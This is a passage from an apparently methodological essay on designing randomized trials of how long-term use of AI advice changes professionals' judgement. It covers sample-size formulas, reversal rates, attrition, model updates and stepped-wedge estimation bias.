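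A pair is one case shown twice. The formula assumes that all 770 pairs are independent, as if each came from a different person. In practice, one person would judge many pairs, and someone who reverses one answer is more likely to reverse others. If each person judges 20 pairs and the correlation between the results for one person's pairs is 0.05, the number of people needed is

people per group = 770 × [1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05] / 20 ≈ 76

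after rounding up. The correlation is an assumption that a pilot should check, because at 0.15 the study would need 149 people per group. Adding more cases per person helps only up to a point. With a correlation of 0.05, the number can't fall below about 39 per group, however many pairs each person judges.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.5 per cent for new causal claims, which would raise the number of people needed from 76 to about 130. If researchers expected a fifth of the staff to leave, they would have to recruit 95 people instead of 76.

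A double wedge with 76 people in every withdrawal group would be very large, but two groups can be enough if coherence is the main question. Researchers could randomise 152 people to work with or without advice for a year, then test everyone on 20 pairs without advice and 20 with it. Each person would do 80 readings, which would take less than three hours at two minutes a reading. The results would cover all four combinations of past exposure and current advice. People who worked without the tool should do the unadvised test first, so that they remain new to the advice as long as possible.

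This saving has a drawback, because the coherence results would come from test sessions instead of ordinary work. Doctors may concentrate harder on a test, and a session without advice differs from losing the software for months. Hiding some repeat cases in the normal workload would show whether the test results hold there, provided nobody acts on the duplicate reports.

### Results that would support or refute a change

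The table shows possible results at the end of the year. It assumes that people who never had advice at work reverse 8 per cent of their answers when they first see advice in the test. Unless stated otherwise, it also assumes that they reverse 20 per cent without advice and that long-term users follow the advice in 60 per cent of cases.

| Long-term users, without advice | Long-term users, with advice | Other result | What it would show |
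|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 6% | Their unaided accuracy is higher | They learned a consistent and useful rule |
| 14% | 6% | Their unaided errors match the software's | They became more consistent partly by copying its mistakes |
| 20% | 8% | – | No lasting change; advice makes answers more consistent only while people see it |
| 20% | 3% | They follow the advice on 85% of cases | They rely on it more, but their own judgement is no more consistent |
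| 26% | 10% | – | Their own judgement became less consistent, which the advice partly hides |
| 14% | 6% | People who never had advice also reverse 14% without it | Something else, such as practice at the test, made everyone more consistent |

The claim that exposure to AI advice makes people's own judgement more coherent would be wrong if long-term users still reversed 20 per cent of their unaided answers, the same rate as people who never had advice. It would also be wrong if both groups had improved equally. A low reversal rate with advice would not be evidence for the claim, because a stable adviser produces a low rate even on the first day.

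A finding of no difference rules out a change only if the estimate is precise. With 76 people per group and no observed difference, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 4 points lower to 4 points higher. That rules out a rise of 6 points but not one of 3. The study would need about 135 people per group to rule out a change of 3 points in either direction. Researchers should decide in advance what size of change would be too small to matter, because otherwise anyone who expected a change can always say that the study was not large enough.

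The other measures could lead to a different conclusion. The reversal rate might stay at 20 per cent while long-term users increasingly made advised decisions that contradicted the probability they had recorded. If they also felt greater ownership of these decisions, the questionnaire would measure how comfortable they were with the software rather than whether they agreed with it.

### Colleagues, leavers and missing answers

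Wang and Baiocchi assume that one person's advice has no effect on another person's decisions. But in a hospital, one doctor's complaint about false alarms can change how a colleague treats the next alert. Doctors also share resources, so if the software leads those who receive its advice to send more patients to intensive care, fewer beds remain for other doctors' patients.

The usual solution is to randomise whole hospitals or departments, as 11 of the 274 trials did with groups of decision-makers. This makes a double wedge much harder to run. With 200 doctors in 20 hospitals, each of the ten groups in the five-month design would have only two hospitals, compared with ten per group in a two-group trial, so one unusual hospital could distort a result.

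People who are supposed to work without AI may use it anyway. *Principles and Guidelines* names unsanctioned use as a threat to these trials and recommends monitoring it. If 40 per cent of the comparison group privately used a chatbot as helpful as the official tool, a trial would measure a true effect of 10 points as 6 points.

When staff leave during a study, their group's measured coherence can change even if no individual's does. Suppose 80 of 100 advised radiologists reverse 16 per cent of their answers and the other 20 reverse 36 per cent, so the average is 20 per cent. If those 20 dislike the software and leave, the average falls to 16 per cent although nobody has become more consistent. Researchers should report departures separately for each group, test leavers if they can, and calculate how different the missing people would have to be to overturn the result.

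When the correct answers are unknown, coherence is easier to measure than accuracy because researchers can still count reversals. But they need correct answers to tell useful learning from a copied bias. They can include old cases with known outcomes, such as scans followed by a biopsy, along with some that the software is known to get wrong. Ulery and colleagues knew which fingerprints matched because they had collected them under controlled conditions. They had no such standard for whether a blurred print contained enough information to reach a conclusion, so they used agreement among examiners instead.

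### Software that changes during the study

It is hard to keep an AI system unchanged for a year. At Penda, engineers made the software faster in the first month of the study, while clinicians were still getting used to it. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model version, but a hospital may not want to withhold an update that finds more cancers. The fixed version may also no longer be in use by the time the study ends.

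New users at each stage are especially useful if the model changes. Suppose the maker releases a better version in month 3, and people starting in month 4 gain 11 points where earlier starters gained 8. The rise must come from the new version or from something else that changed at work, not from habituation. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (2024) shows that if researchers confuse the time since a person started with the calendar date, the estimate can have the opposite sign to the true effect.

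An update can also make people's experience out of date. A radiologist who has learned that the software misses cancers near the edge of the image may keep checking there after a new version fixes that problem and starts making mistakes elsewhere. Researchers can measure how much the advice has changed by using shadow logging, in which the organisation runs two versions on the same cases but shows staff only one version's output. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a meeting of university researchers and technology companies, describes this method.

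Language models are harder to study because they may adapt to each user. Wang and Baiocchi exclude such systems because their study design assumes fixed software that gives a single recommendation. If a doctor makes different decisions after a year with a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, the doctor may have changed, the chatbot may have changed, or both.

A study could separate these possibilities by giving long-term users some test cases with their own assistant and others with a fresh copy that has no memory of those users. If they used the fresh copy differently from new users, the difference would come from the people. If they did better with their own assistant, its adaptation would be helping. For repeat cases, researchers should show the assistant's first reply again, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently and cause reversals that have nothing to do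 with the doctor's consistency.

People also find new uses for these systems. Chou and colleagues give the example of programmers who use a coding agent for routine debugging during a two-week experiment and later use it to move whole programs to new software. They point out that reweighting the experiment's results can't show the agent's effect on the new task. They add that someone put off by a bad early experience may not return even after the model improves, so a long study should record who stops using the tool as well as how the remaining users perform.

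### What cheaper studies can establish

An organisation can learn something useful without a full double wedge. Software outages show how well long-term users perform without advice, as they did for the customer-support agents. An employer could strengthen this evidence by switching the advice off at random for short periods, with a second reader as a safeguard where mistakes are dangerous. But a short outage can't show what happens after the advice is removed permanently. It also can't show whether users lost a skill or never had that skill, unless some colleagues have never had the tool.

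An organisation can make that comparison with little extra effort by keeping a small random group without the tool after everyone else gets it. Chou and colleagues recommend such holdbacks for measuring long-term effects. A hospital with 400 doctors could withhold a new tool from 40 of them, chosen at random, for a year and then give both groups the same unaided test. The estimate would be rough, but the study would avoid the main weakness of the Polish colonoscopy study, which had to compare doctors with their own earlier results.

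Many organisations already introduce software in stages. If they choose the order at random, the rollout becomes an experiment that can measure the immediate and habituation effects. It can't measure the skilling effect, because nobody stops receiving the advice. Once every site has started, it also can't measure a long-term effect, because no group without the advice remains for comparison.

The standard statistical model for staged rollouts assumes that the tool has its full effect at once and that the effect stays constant. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, show that if the effect changes with exposure, the model's estimate is a weighted sum of the effects at different lengths of exposure, and some of the weights can be negative. Suppose four groups of clinics start in months 2 to 5, and half the variation in their monthly averages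 comes from lasting differences between clinics. Their formula gives the weights below. The effects are invented, for a tool that staff take two months to learn.

| Month of use | True effect | Weight in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 points | 0.90 |
| Second | 0 points | 0.30 |
| Third | 5 points | −0.05 |
| Fourth | 10 points | −0.15 |

The true average effect is 3.75 points, but the model estimates 5 × (−0.05) + 10 × (−0.15) = −1.75, so a useful tool appears to do harm. The model treats clinics that started early as a stable comparison for those that started later, so a growing benefit in the early clinics lowers the estimate. In the scenarios in *A Framework for Parametric Time-Varying Treatment Effects* (2026), the same mistake often biased the estimate by more than 100 per cent. Researchers can avoid it by estimating a separate effect for each length of exposure. Kenny, Voldal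 and colleagues (2025), in *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies*, distinguish the average effect over a period from the effect at one point in time. A hospital deciding whether to keep a tool needs to know the effect after staff have become used to it.

Short experiments are better suited to showing why judgement changes. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could request help from an AI. They varied the cost of a request, and people asked more often when help was cheaper. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their scores with the AI overstated how well they would later do without it. People who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more, but they chose how hard to try, so ability or motivation may explain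 some of the difference.

Experiments like this are an inexpensive way to compare ways of offering help, and Liu and colleagues needed only one session to measure what happens right after people lose the help. Neither can show what happens after a year at work. In a study described in *Open Questions*, Riedl and Bogert followed chess players over time and found that whether they improved depended on how they chose to use AI feedback. Such studies cover much longer periods, but the players who studied their mistakes might have improved anyway.

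Researchers could test whether a laboratory result about changing judgement transfers to normal work by closely matching the two settings. The same radiologists would judge the same kinds of cases in a laboratory and during normal shifts, with the same software and the same disguised repeats. If their reversal rates changed by similar amounts after 300 advised cases in each setting, shorter laboratory studies would become a more credible guide to the first weeks of use. If the results differed, the researchers could add interruptions, time pressure or delayed feedback to the laboratory task one at a time to look for the cause.
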